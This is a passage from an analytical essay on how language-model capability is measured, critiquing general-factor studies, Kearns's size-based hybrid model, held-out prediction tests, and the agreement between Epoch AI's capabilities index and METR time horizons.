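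The evidence for specialisation beneath the general factor is weaker. After Krakauer removed the largest component from the five benchmarks, the correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, which the paper treats as a sign of specialisation. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so removing it forces each model's remainders to add up to about zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero must correlate negatively on average, at about −1/4 if their variances are similar, so we would expect a value near −0.24 with or without specialisation. The individual correlations are more interesting, since competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated at 0.59, but they come from 19 models and a small part of the variance.

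A different problem is that many language models are slightly altered versions of others, whereas people who take a psychological test are separate individuals. Suppose a table has 100 rows, made up of 20 models repeated five times each. The correlations are the same as for the 20 models alone, but parallel analysis compares the table with random tables of 100 independent rows, where chance produces smaller eigenvalues than it would with 20 rows. An accidental pattern among the 20 models can then look like a factor. Fit indices and margins of error are also calculated as if all 100 rows were independent.

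Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and used similarities in scores, names and sizes to remove copies, which left 591. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 gave similar results, so the general factor did not depend on how strictly they removed copies. Their method could still miss related models with dissimilar names. The median model had 7.24 billion parameters, about the size of Mistral 7B. Many developers have adapted that open model, so a good part of the sample probably descends from it. In the safety study, 36 of the original 192 models came from Alibaba. When one family makes up much of a sample, its peculiarities can show up as a factor. The InstructGPT models nearly produced one, though they were only two of the 29 rows.

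Shared training data could also strengthen a general factor, since most developers train on overlapping text from the internet. Data that is identical for every model cannot explain why their scores differ. But if developers all mix code, mathematics and ordinary prose in similar proportions, few models will be strong in one and weak in another. The models will differ mainly in how much they have learned from the mixture, which affects every benchmark at once. Developers also know which benchmarks people watch and work to raise scores on all of them.

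Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that fit the scores equally well. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers fund work on each. The distinction matters for forecasting because in a contingent world a model would not become good at a task that nobody had trained it for. Epoch AI counts the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

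A better test would check whether scores on a task that developers have not trained for still follow the general factor. Such tasks are hard to find, because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close by adapting three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and giving them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, which supports the idea of a broad ability. But one of the tests, a set of picture puzzles in which the model must find the missing piece of a pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the puzzles could be unrelated to general capability or about as closely related to it as coding is to mathematics.

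## Rival capability models fitted to the same data

The factor studies disagreed partly because they used different language models and different benchmarks. Kearns removed this source of disagreement by fitting several statistical models to a single table of scores. The table covers 4,395 language models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The makers of this benchmark chose puzzles on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater. In one subtask, the language model must work out who holds which ball after a series of swaps, and in another, which of two sentences is sarcastic.

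Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a proxy for parameter count, and that a statistical model that accounts for size explains and predicts scores better. The data support some of this, but the case against the general factor is much weaker than it looks.

### Three ways to handle size and error

For the whole table of scores B, the latent factor model described earlier is

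B = LF + E,

where F now holds the capabilities of every language model. Each subtask has its own error variance, so a confusing instruction in one subtask does not have to affect the capabilities. Size does not appear anywhere.

The second approach comes from research on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error falls as developers use more computation to train it. An ordinary scaling law applies to one family, meaning language models that share a training recipe and differ in scale, such as the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. Most families have only a handful of members, which makes the fitted curves unreliable. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 language models from 21 families by assuming that they all share a few capabilities and differ only in how efficiently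 they turn computation into them:

S = θ log C + ν,

score = σ(β·S + α).

Here C is training computation, S is the list of capabilities, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. Each family has its own θ and ν, while β and α depend only on the task. To find S, Ruan and colleagues took the first three principal components of ordinary benchmark scores. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and within each family it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation (R² above 0.9). But because principal components include error, the estimated capabilities can reflect the quirks of a single benchmark.

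Kearns's hybrid, the structured capabilities model, keeps the errors of the factor model and makes every capability depend on size:

F = w log n + residual,

where n is the number of parameters and w contains one coefficient for each capability.

| | Factor model | Observational scaling law | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Latent variables | Principal components | Latent variables |
| Role of size | None | Related to the capabilities separately in each family | Affects every capability, with the same coefficients for all families |
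| Error peculiar to one subtask | Estimated separately | Mixed into the capabilities | Estimated separately |

The hybrid also replaces each score B with a transformed score, proportional to

log[(B − c) / (1 − B)],

where c is the score expected from guessing. This turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line, which factor software can handle. On a subtask with two options, scores of 75%, 80%, 90% and 95% become 0, 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20. Five percentage points near the top therefore count twice as much as five points in the middle.

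### What the information criteria reward

A statistical model with more parameters can usually match the data more closely. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares item response models on English science and mathematics questions. The misfit per answer is 0.178 when questions differ only in difficulty, 0.125 when they also differ in discrimination, and 0.122 when the model also allows for guessing. Allowing for guessing reduces the misfit by only 0.003, so it may not be worth the extra parameters.

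Information criteria put a price on such parameters. Kearns uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2d − 2 ln ℓ,

BIC = d ln m − 2 ln ℓ.

Here d is the number of parameters in the statistical model, m is the number of language models, and ℓ is the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the data. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. With 4,395 language models, each additional parameter adds a penalty of 2 points to AIC and 8.4 to BIC.

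The fairest comparison is between the hybrid and a factor model of the same transformed scores.

| | χ² | CFI | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model without size | 1,547 | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 | 222,703 |
| Hybrid | 2,127 | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 | 219,439 |

The factor model fits better by χ², CFI and RMSEA, but the hybrid has the lower AIC and BIC. Kearns calls the hybrid more parsimonious, though it has more parameters. The gap between each model's BIC and AIC implies 104 parameters for the factor model and 109 for the hybrid. The extra five are the effects of size on the five capabilities. They add 10 points to the hybrid's AIC and 42 to its BIC, but its better likelihood lowers both by about 3,305 points, so the penalties have little effect on the comparison.

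The likelihood improves so much because the hybrid takes every language model's size as given. Someone who knows that a language model has 70 billion parameters can guess its scores more accurately than someone who does not. Suppose there were a single, real general capability, that the subtasks measured it almost perfectly, and that size explained half of its variance. Adding size would then lower −2 ln ℓ by about

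4,395 × ln 2 = 3,046.

This is close to the improvement that Kearns found. The AIC and BIC results are therefore good evidence that size helps predict scores, but both criteria would favour the hybrid model by a similar margin if general capability were real and size were one of its causes.

The hybrid is at a disadvantage on the other fit measures because it must also reproduce the correlations between size and all 19 subtasks with only five coefficients, which adds 14 constraints. If all 14 held, χ² should rise by about 14, but it rises by 580. Size therefore does not act entirely through the five capabilities. The departure may be small, though, because even a small one produces a large χ² in a sample this large, and the RMSEA is only slightly worse.

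The sample also includes many adapted versions of the same base models, whereas Ilić and Gignac removed such near-copies from their sample. Including them makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but probably doesn't change which capability model has the better AIC and BIC. If the 4,395 rows were only as informative as 44 independent ones, the gain in fit would still be about 33 points, against penalties of 10 for AIC and 19 for BIC.

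### Whether the general factor is a stand-in for size

In the linear factor model, one factor explains 72% of the subtasks' shared variance. It has the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks, and size explains 47% of its variance. In the hybrid model, the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns takes the lack of a dominant factor in the hybrid as a sign that the one in the linear model was illusory.

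However, unlike the linear factor model, the hybrid includes size and uses transformed scores. Kearns also fitted a factor model to the transformed scores without including size, and it divides the variance almost exactly as the hybrid does.

| Statistical model | Scores | Includes size | Shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear factor model | Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed factor model | Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
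| Hybrid | Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The transformation appears to account for nearly all of the change. Kearns mentions that the two transformed models have similar factors but still attributes the change to size.

The transformation also cannot have removed the tendency of language models that do well on one subtask to do well on the others. It stretches the scale of each subtask without changing the order of the language models, so the rank correlations between subtasks, which average 0.64, stay the same. A general factor that accounts for this pattern may have been divided among several correlated factors, just as the general ability in the earlier coding and translation example could be rewritten as two correlated abilities.

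Checking this directly would require the correlations between Kearns's factors. The statistical model allows such correlations, but Kearns reports neither their values nor the rotation. The factors' published relations with size are a rough substitute. Size explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the hybrid's three main factors. If the factors had only size in common, the correlation between any two would be the product of their correlations with size, or about 0.4 to 0.5. Unless something else lowers these correlations, the hybrid therefore still contains a general factor one level up, and size is at least part of it.

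Kearns reads the three factors as capabilities that appear at different model sizes. The earliest covers simple counting and parsing, the next covers sarcasm and everyday causal judgement, and the last covers keeping track of a sequence of events. This is plausible, but a single ability could produce a similar pattern if the subtasks differed in difficulty, because a hard subtask separates language models only once they can beat guessing. The transformation should correct for this, but it works badly near the guessing rate. On 250 questions with two options, luck typically moves a score by about 3 percentage points, so scores of 51% and 54% are hard to tell apart. Yet the transformation turns them into −3.9 and −2.4, a gap almost as wide as the one it puts between 75% and 91%.

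A more direct way to test the size explanation is to subtract the effect of size from every subtask and see how much of the general pattern remains. When Kearns did this in a preliminary analysis, the average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, found something similar in 54 open-weight language models that took text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The largest component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of size, but subtracting the effect of size reduced its share of the variance only from 39% to 27%. In both studies, size explains a good part of the general pattern, but most of it remains.

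A defender of the size explanation could reply that the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of training text, so if one of two language models with 8 billion parameters is trained on 15 times as much text, it uses 15 times as much computation. The leaderboard reports parameters but not tokens, so *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) had to rely on token counts collected by hand. Controlling for a better measure of scale might remove more of the general factor. Ruan and colleagues found a close relation between computation and their first component, which also favours this view, but the relation holds only within model families. Across families, the same amount of computation produces different levels of capability. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling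 Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that patterns specific to particular skills and families describe scaling better than a single overall law does.

General capability could be real even if it were very closely related to model size. Among schoolchildren, arm length, leg length and weight all rise with age, so a general factor of body size would correlate strongly with age. Body size is still real, and age is one of its causes. Similarly, if extra parameters make a language model better at many things, its general capability should correlate with its size. The name "general capability" would be misleading only if, among models of the same size, those that did well on some tasks had no tendency to do well on others. The correlations that remain after subtracting the effect of size suggest that they do have this tendency.

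### Predicting a subtask that was left out

Observational scaling laws were built for prediction, and Ruan and colleagues tested them under fairly demanding conditions. They fitted the curves to 47 language models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 larger models on tasks where earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability. The components predicted these scores much better than training computation did. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up well that September on 20 newly collected models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks from weaker models, but this test provides less evidence because they held out only one or two models on each agent benchmark.

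Kearns used a similar test to compare the hybrid with the scaling-law approach. The test removes one subtask, extracts capabilities from the other 18, and fits the relationship between those capabilities and the missing subtask using the weakest 80% of language models. It then predicts the scores of the strongest 20% on the missing subtask. Kearns repeated this for all 19 subtasks and added a baseline that predicts from the number of parameters alone. The figures are mean squared errors on the transformed scale, so lower is better.

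| Held-out subtask | Hybrid | Observational scaling law | Size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal sequences | 5.879 | 10.087 | 25.289 |
| Web of lies | 4.835 | 5.500 | 7.084 |
| Navigate | 0.504 | 1.260 | 3.926 |
| Object counting | 0.661 | 0.470 | 0.783 |
| Average of all 19 | 1.156 | 1.473 | 3.561 |
| Average without temporal sequences | 0.894 | 0.995 | 2.354 |

The hybrid has the lowest average error and beats the scaling-law approach on 12 of the 19 subtasks. But two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about 36% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The test behind that figure treats the two methods' errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. Testing the 19 differences gives p of about 0.18, which is stronger but still weak evidence of a difference.

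One subtask, temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of the hybrid's average advantage. Its questions are about when a person could have been free to do something, given where others saw them during the day. The transformation may exaggerate the subtask's importance, because it stretches differences between nearly perfect scores and the test covers only the strongest language models. With four answer options, going from 98% to 99% counts about 13 times as much as going from 60% to 61%. Measuring the errors in percentage points as well would show whether the advantage matters in practice.

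The design also makes it hard to say why the hybrid did better, if it did. Kearns extracted the hybrid's capabilities from transformed scores but, following Ruan and colleagues, extracted the principal components from raw scores. Any advantage could come from the hybrid's treatment of error, its use of size, or just the transformation. Two more comparisons would help separate these explanations, one using principal components of the transformed scores and the other using the transformed factor model without size.

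Both methods beat size alone on all 19 subtasks, and by a wide margin on average. This is the experiment's clearest result. It counts against the claim that the general factor is only a stand-in for size, because a language model's scores on other subtasks contain a great deal of information that its parameter count does not.

### One dimension or several

A plain average of scores is the simplest capability model, but it works badly when systems answer different questions. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) gives the example of a system with ability 2.0 answering questions of difficulty 1.0, and another with ability −0.5 answering questions of difficulty −1.5. Both are one unit above their questions, so both average about 73%. Item response theory can correct for this because it estimates difficulty separately from ability, but it does not always predict scores better. *Query-efficient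 model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) used small samples of questions to predict full benchmark scores for families of systems left out of the fitting. The simplest item response model matched or beat the plain average on law, medicine and mathematics benchmarks but did much worse on WMT-14, a translation benchmark.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The researchers collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their preferred statistical model gives each language model a general ability and three further abilities, and questions differ in how much they draw on the further three. They fitted it to 55 of the language models, then used the other ten's answers to a small number of questions to predict their average scores on 112 tasks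 that those questions did not come from.

With 16 well-chosen questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. The model with several abilities predicted more accurately than the one with a single ability, and its advantage grew as the questions came from more tasks. The advantage was much smaller when the researchers predicted performance on new questions from tasks they had already sampled. This makes sense because a single ability can summarise performance on similar tasks quite well, but different tasks may draw on different mixtures of abilities.

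An ordinary regression predicted best when all the questions came from one task or when there were about a thousand questions or more. It had an advantage because the researchers trained a new regression for each target task. Even so, a method without latent abilities can predict better than methods that include them, so predictive success alone is weak evidence that the abilities are real.

Hou and colleagues got different results when they left out one family at a time and predicted each of its 13 task scores from its scores on the other 12. Adding a second component reduced the error by 3.2%, with an interval from −1.5% to 15.7%, so the gain could easily be zero. Dividing the tasks into five groups that psychologists would recognise, including working memory and social reasoning, reduced the error by 3.0%, but about 15% of all 600,600 possible groupings with the same sizes did at least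 as well.

This failure is informative because Hou and colleagues checked whether their method could detect real groups. They simulated scores with groups about as strong as those in a human sample, and the correct grouping ranked in the top 5% in 97 of 100 simulations. The cognitive labels therefore seem to fit these language models less well than they fit people. The estimated reduction in error is a less sensitive measure, since its interval excluded zero in only 26 of the 100 simulations.

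The two studies are compatible. Several distinct abilities are much harder to detect with 13 tasks than with 163. Krumdick and colleagues also split their language models at random, so the ten they tested could have close relatives among the other 55. Habits shared within a model family can then be mistaken for abilities that improve prediction. Hou and colleagues prevented this by holding out whole families. Repeating Krumdick and colleagues' comparison that way would show how much of the benefit of extra dimensions remains.

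*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) compares eight statistical models of AI agents' success at scientific tasks. It selects one by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests each model's predictions on data left out of the fit. In the selected model, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the software around the language model for 1.5%. The study included more than 25,000 runs but only three language models, so it provides little evidence about how reasoning ability varies among language models in general.

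### When prediction can and cannot decide

Researchers can use held-out data to choose between capability models that make different predictions. A model based on size alone predicts less accurately than models that include capabilities, because it gives every language model with 8 billion parameters the same score, and their real scores differ. Answers to individual questions can distinguish capability models that predict total scores equally well. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, the benchmark that Kearns used, and found that language models with similar totals can succeed on different questions. Predicting individual answers is therefore a harder test of a statistical model than predicting only the total.

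No amount of held-out data can choose between capability models that always make the same predictions. Suppose the best prediction for a new benchmark is

0.5 × coding ability + 0.3 × translation ability.

Another researcher might describe the same language models by their general level, which is the average of the two abilities, and their leaning towards code, which is half the difference. The same prediction is then

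0.8 × general level + 0.2 × leaning towards code.

Both formulas give 0.5 for a language model with a coding ability of 1 and a translation ability of 0, and they agree for every other language model too. One researcher uses a general factor and the other does not, but their predictions will have identical errors on new data. Kearns's held-out test therefore cannot determine whether there is one general capability or three separate ones, because its final regression can combine the factors in whatever way predicts best.

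Existing capability models can come close to a tie in predictive accuracy. *Sloth* (2024) presents a scaling model that estimates skills such as following instructions, and compares it with the method of Ruan and colleagues. When each method used three skills, the two had similar prediction errors on new data for a coding task and a test of emotional intelligence. Some of the skills they estimated looked alike, but the two sets didn't match one to one. A developer could therefore use either method to forecast a score, but would get different answers from them about what skills a language model has.

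Researchers could test the size explanation with data they already have, by analysing only language models of similar size, such as those with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the general factor is a stand-in for size, the correlations between subtasks should nearly disappear within that group. Testing Kearns's three capabilities would take an experiment, such as training copies of one language model to keep track of a sequence of events, using material unlike the benchmark's. If keeping track of events is a separate capability, scores on temporal sequences and on tracking shuffled objects should rise together, while scores on recognising sarcasm should hardly change.

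## The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR time horizons compared

The statistical models that Kearns compared all used the same table of scores, so any flaw in the table affected them all. Scales that different organisations build from different tests should be less likely to share flaws. The two best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks, and the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR measures in hours using its own tasks. Researchers have also used one scale to predict the other, and those forecasts can be checked.

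### How Epoch AI builds its index

A benchmark can separate models only while their scores are well away from 0% and 100%, and most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by linking 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope and σ is the S-shaped curve of item response theory. The formula treats a whole benchmark as if it were a single question. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4o (capability 1.77) should score 33% and GPT-5 (2.65) should score 88%.

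The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models, which fill about a fifth of the table. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced these scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or training compute. They say that one number cannot capture everything a model can do, and that they assumed it could for simplicity.

The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which makes one original unit equal to about 24 points. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI refits the whole table as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if no one retests it.

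### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time that people need. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits the curve

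P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task. The horizon h is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. It should complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this agent would be 24 minutes.

METR's curve has the same shape as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. But METR measures the difficulty of most tasks by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from AI models' scores. The two scales are therefore more independent than two indices calculated from benchmark scores would be.

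A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster. The agent has an even chance of success on average across tasks of that length, but its chance varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completes about a third, always fails about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

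### Converting one scale into the other

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models for which METR had published horizons. When they tested the line on the remaining models, the R² was 0.85. For individual benchmarks, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 with enough data. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

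The figure of 0.85 is also based on few models. The researchers' remarks about sample sizes imply that roughly 26 models had both measures, which leaves about ten for the test. With ten models, an R² of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.96. Mordi, writing for the website Aigazine, reported a later figure of 0.92 from Epoch AI. That is well inside this range, so the rise need not mean that the relationship became closer.

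The fitted line is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, this gives exp(5.20) = 181 minutes, or about 3 hours, about a third more than METR measured. Doubling the horizon takes ln 2 / 3.69 = 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 points on the public index. Epoch AI's page gives roughly 5 points per doubling at the index's launch.

A rule of thumb that starts from GPT-5 is therefore

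horizon in hours = 2.28 × 2^((ECI − 150)/5).

Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154 in Epoch AI's data, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The rule converts this to a time horizon of 4.0 hours, with a range from 2.8 to 7.3 hours. Even if the conversion is exact, a few points of uncertainty in the index become a wide range in hours.

### Predictions checked against later measurements

Ho and colleagues split the models at random, so both groups contained old and new models, and the test mostly measured how well the line fills gaps between known cases. Predicting the horizons of new models at the top of the range is harder. In December 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to predict horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

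METR first estimated GPT-5.2's time horizon at 6.6 hours, according to *AGI Progress Journal* (2026). In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected figure as about 5.9 hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes.

| Model | Predicted from the ECI | Measured by METR | Error of the prediction |
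|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | −47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | −41% |

The errors come to 0.9 and 0.75 of a doubling, or about four to five ECI points. That is within the uncertainty of a single ECI score, if Gemini 3 Pro's interval is typical. METR's measurements are uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the lower end is less than half the estimate. The interval for a five-hour horizon should be narrower, because METR has more tasks of about that length, but an error of slightly less than one doubling would not be surprising.

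The predictions based on the ECI did worse on the order of the models. Epoch AI predicted the longest horizon for Gemini 3 Pro. In Metavert's ranking of METR's early 2026 results, Opus 4.6 came first and GPT-5.2 second, so Gemini 3 Pro was below 5.9 hours and behind a model that the ECI had put well below it. One possible reason is that METR tests mainly software work, while the ECI also counts mathematics, science and vision. Ho and colleagues had found that Claude models did better than their capability implied on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. A general index would then predict too short a horizon for models that are especially good at code.

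#### Forecasts from Anthropic's index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, it uses Epoch AI's method and public data on about 300 models, and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In 2026 a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI read the values off Anthropic's published chart and fitted a line to METR's horizons. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon and makes these predictions:

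| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

The high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two measures of progress will correlate strongly across a short series of models that each improve on the last. The predictions for the 50% horizon were also nearly impossible to check. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said at the same time that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The prediction of 40.3 hours fits that estimate, but so would 17 or 400. METR says it has no horizon for Opus 4.7.

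The consultant had foreseen this difficulty and proposed comparing the 80% horizons instead, because the longest task in METR's suite took 30 hours and very few took more than 16. Both predictions of the 80% horizon fall well within the suite's range.

### Why the scales could agree without confirming each other

Both scales rise with release date, and this alone could produce most of the correlation. If the date explained 90% of the variance in each of the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon, the two would have an R² of 0.81 even if they had nothing else in common.

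The conversion rate may have the same origin. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Dividing 14 by 2.8 gives 5 points per doubling, the rate Epoch AI reported. The rate can therefore be derived from the two trends alone, without comparing any single model's two scores.

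The predictions of December 2025 should therefore be judged against a forecast that uses only release dates. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 2.28 hours. METR (2026), in the announcement of its enlarged task suite, gives a long-run doubling time of 196 days. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives 3.4 hours for Opus 4.5 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5.2. Both are closer to METR's measurements than the ECI predictions were, and the faster recent trend would have been closer still, at 4.1 and 4.4 hours. Two models are too few to conclude that the ECI adds no predictive information beyond the release date, but they provide no evidence that it does, and a correlation of 0.92 across several years cannot provide it.

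Researchers can remove the trend by comparing models from the same few months. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 came out within a month of each other, and their order differed between the two scales. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out on 5 February 2026, and METR first estimated their time horizons at 14.5 and 6.5 hours. By the launch rule, that gap corresponds to nearly 6 ECI points, a difference that would be easy to look for in the index. With more such pairs, or by subtracting each scale's trend as Krakauer did for individual benchmarks, researchers could test whether a model that is above trend on one scale also tends to be above trend on the other.

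#### Common inputs and common aims

The two scales do not share their main data, as the ECI did not include METR's tasks when Epoch AI launched it. They are not fully separate, though, because one of the ECI's inputs is WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that METR supports and whose maker has also used it to calculate time horizons. A more important common influence is that developers put a great deal of effort into coding and other tasks that a computer can mark, and both scales consist largely of such tasks. If a company trains for them, its models will rise on both scales whether or not they improve at anything else. This is a form of the shared method error discussed earlier, and agreement between the scales would not reveal it.

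#### The acceleration of 2024

The risk is clearest in a claim about the speed of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and calls this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* cites the ECI as a "sanity check" on the faster growth in METR's figures.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* offers another explanation. From 2024 on, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers were training the new reasoning models for. These benchmarks separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. As the mix of benchmarks shifts towards what the newest models do best, the index can rise faster even if their general abilities do not.

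METR's suite similarly joins two kinds of task. Most of the easiest quarter are single software actions that take people seconds or minutes, and most of the rest are longer pieces of work that require many actions in a row. A model that performs each action correctly 90% of the time completes a ten-action task 35% of the time, and one that performs each correctly 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. Small improvements in accuracy on each action therefore have large effects on the longer tasks. The essay shows that progress on METR's suite speeds up at about the point where models finish the easiest quarter of the tasks.

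According to the essay, this is far from conclusive. Sharper benchmarks are a problem only if the fitted slopes fail to correct for them, and a real acceleration would have produced much the same graphs. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose make-up did not change, shows no acceleration, which slightly supports the explanation. The explanation is plausible enough that the two accelerations should not count as two independent findings.

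### Whether either scale has a natural unit

The same essay makes the more basic objection that no scale of AI capability has steps of known size. Its example is METR's scale, on which Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain between these two versions would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

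Taking the logarithm removes the absurdity, since the same step is then 1.3 doublings. The essay justifies this on grounds unrelated to AI. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person takes some multiple of an abler person's time. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. An hour on METR's scale is thus an hour for a particular group of people, and the exponential growth in horizons may reflect how people work as much as how AI improves.

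Epoch AI argues that the ECI's scale is already linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, this means that equal steps in capability always add the same amount to the log-odds of a model's score on a given benchmark. If ten points take a model from 50% to 73% on some benchmark, the next ten take it to 88%. Epoch AI also notes that absolute values mean nothing on their own, and that other things people care about, such as time horizons, need not be linear in ECI points.

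The objection is that those two steps may not be the same size, and we cannot settle this from the scores because other curves fit them about as well. Ho and colleagues also fitted a version that replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two versions had R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

People's impressions do not support the claim about equally impressive steps either. Ho and colleagues report that many people found the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although they estimated with their model that it was about twice as large. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that their data on the oldest models are sparse. Both explanations are reasonable, but if impressions can be wrong in this way, it is hard to see what evidence could show that the unit is right.

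The objection does not affect rankings. It also does not affect predictions of hours from the ECI, because a matching change in the conversion formula would undo any stretching of the index. It does affect the claim that progress has accelerated from 6 points a year to 14, and Ho and colleagues' proposal to use their method as an early warning that AI is speeding up its own development. In their simulations, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but the simulations used synthetic data, and real benchmarks may behave differently.

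### METR's task suite and the newest models

In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged task suite as nearly saturated, with few tasks left that were hard enough. When few tasks remain unsolved, details of the analysis have more effect on the estimated horizons. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the correction of March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

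At this end of the scale, succeeding at more short tasks can also shorten a model's fitted time horizon. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data shortens its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

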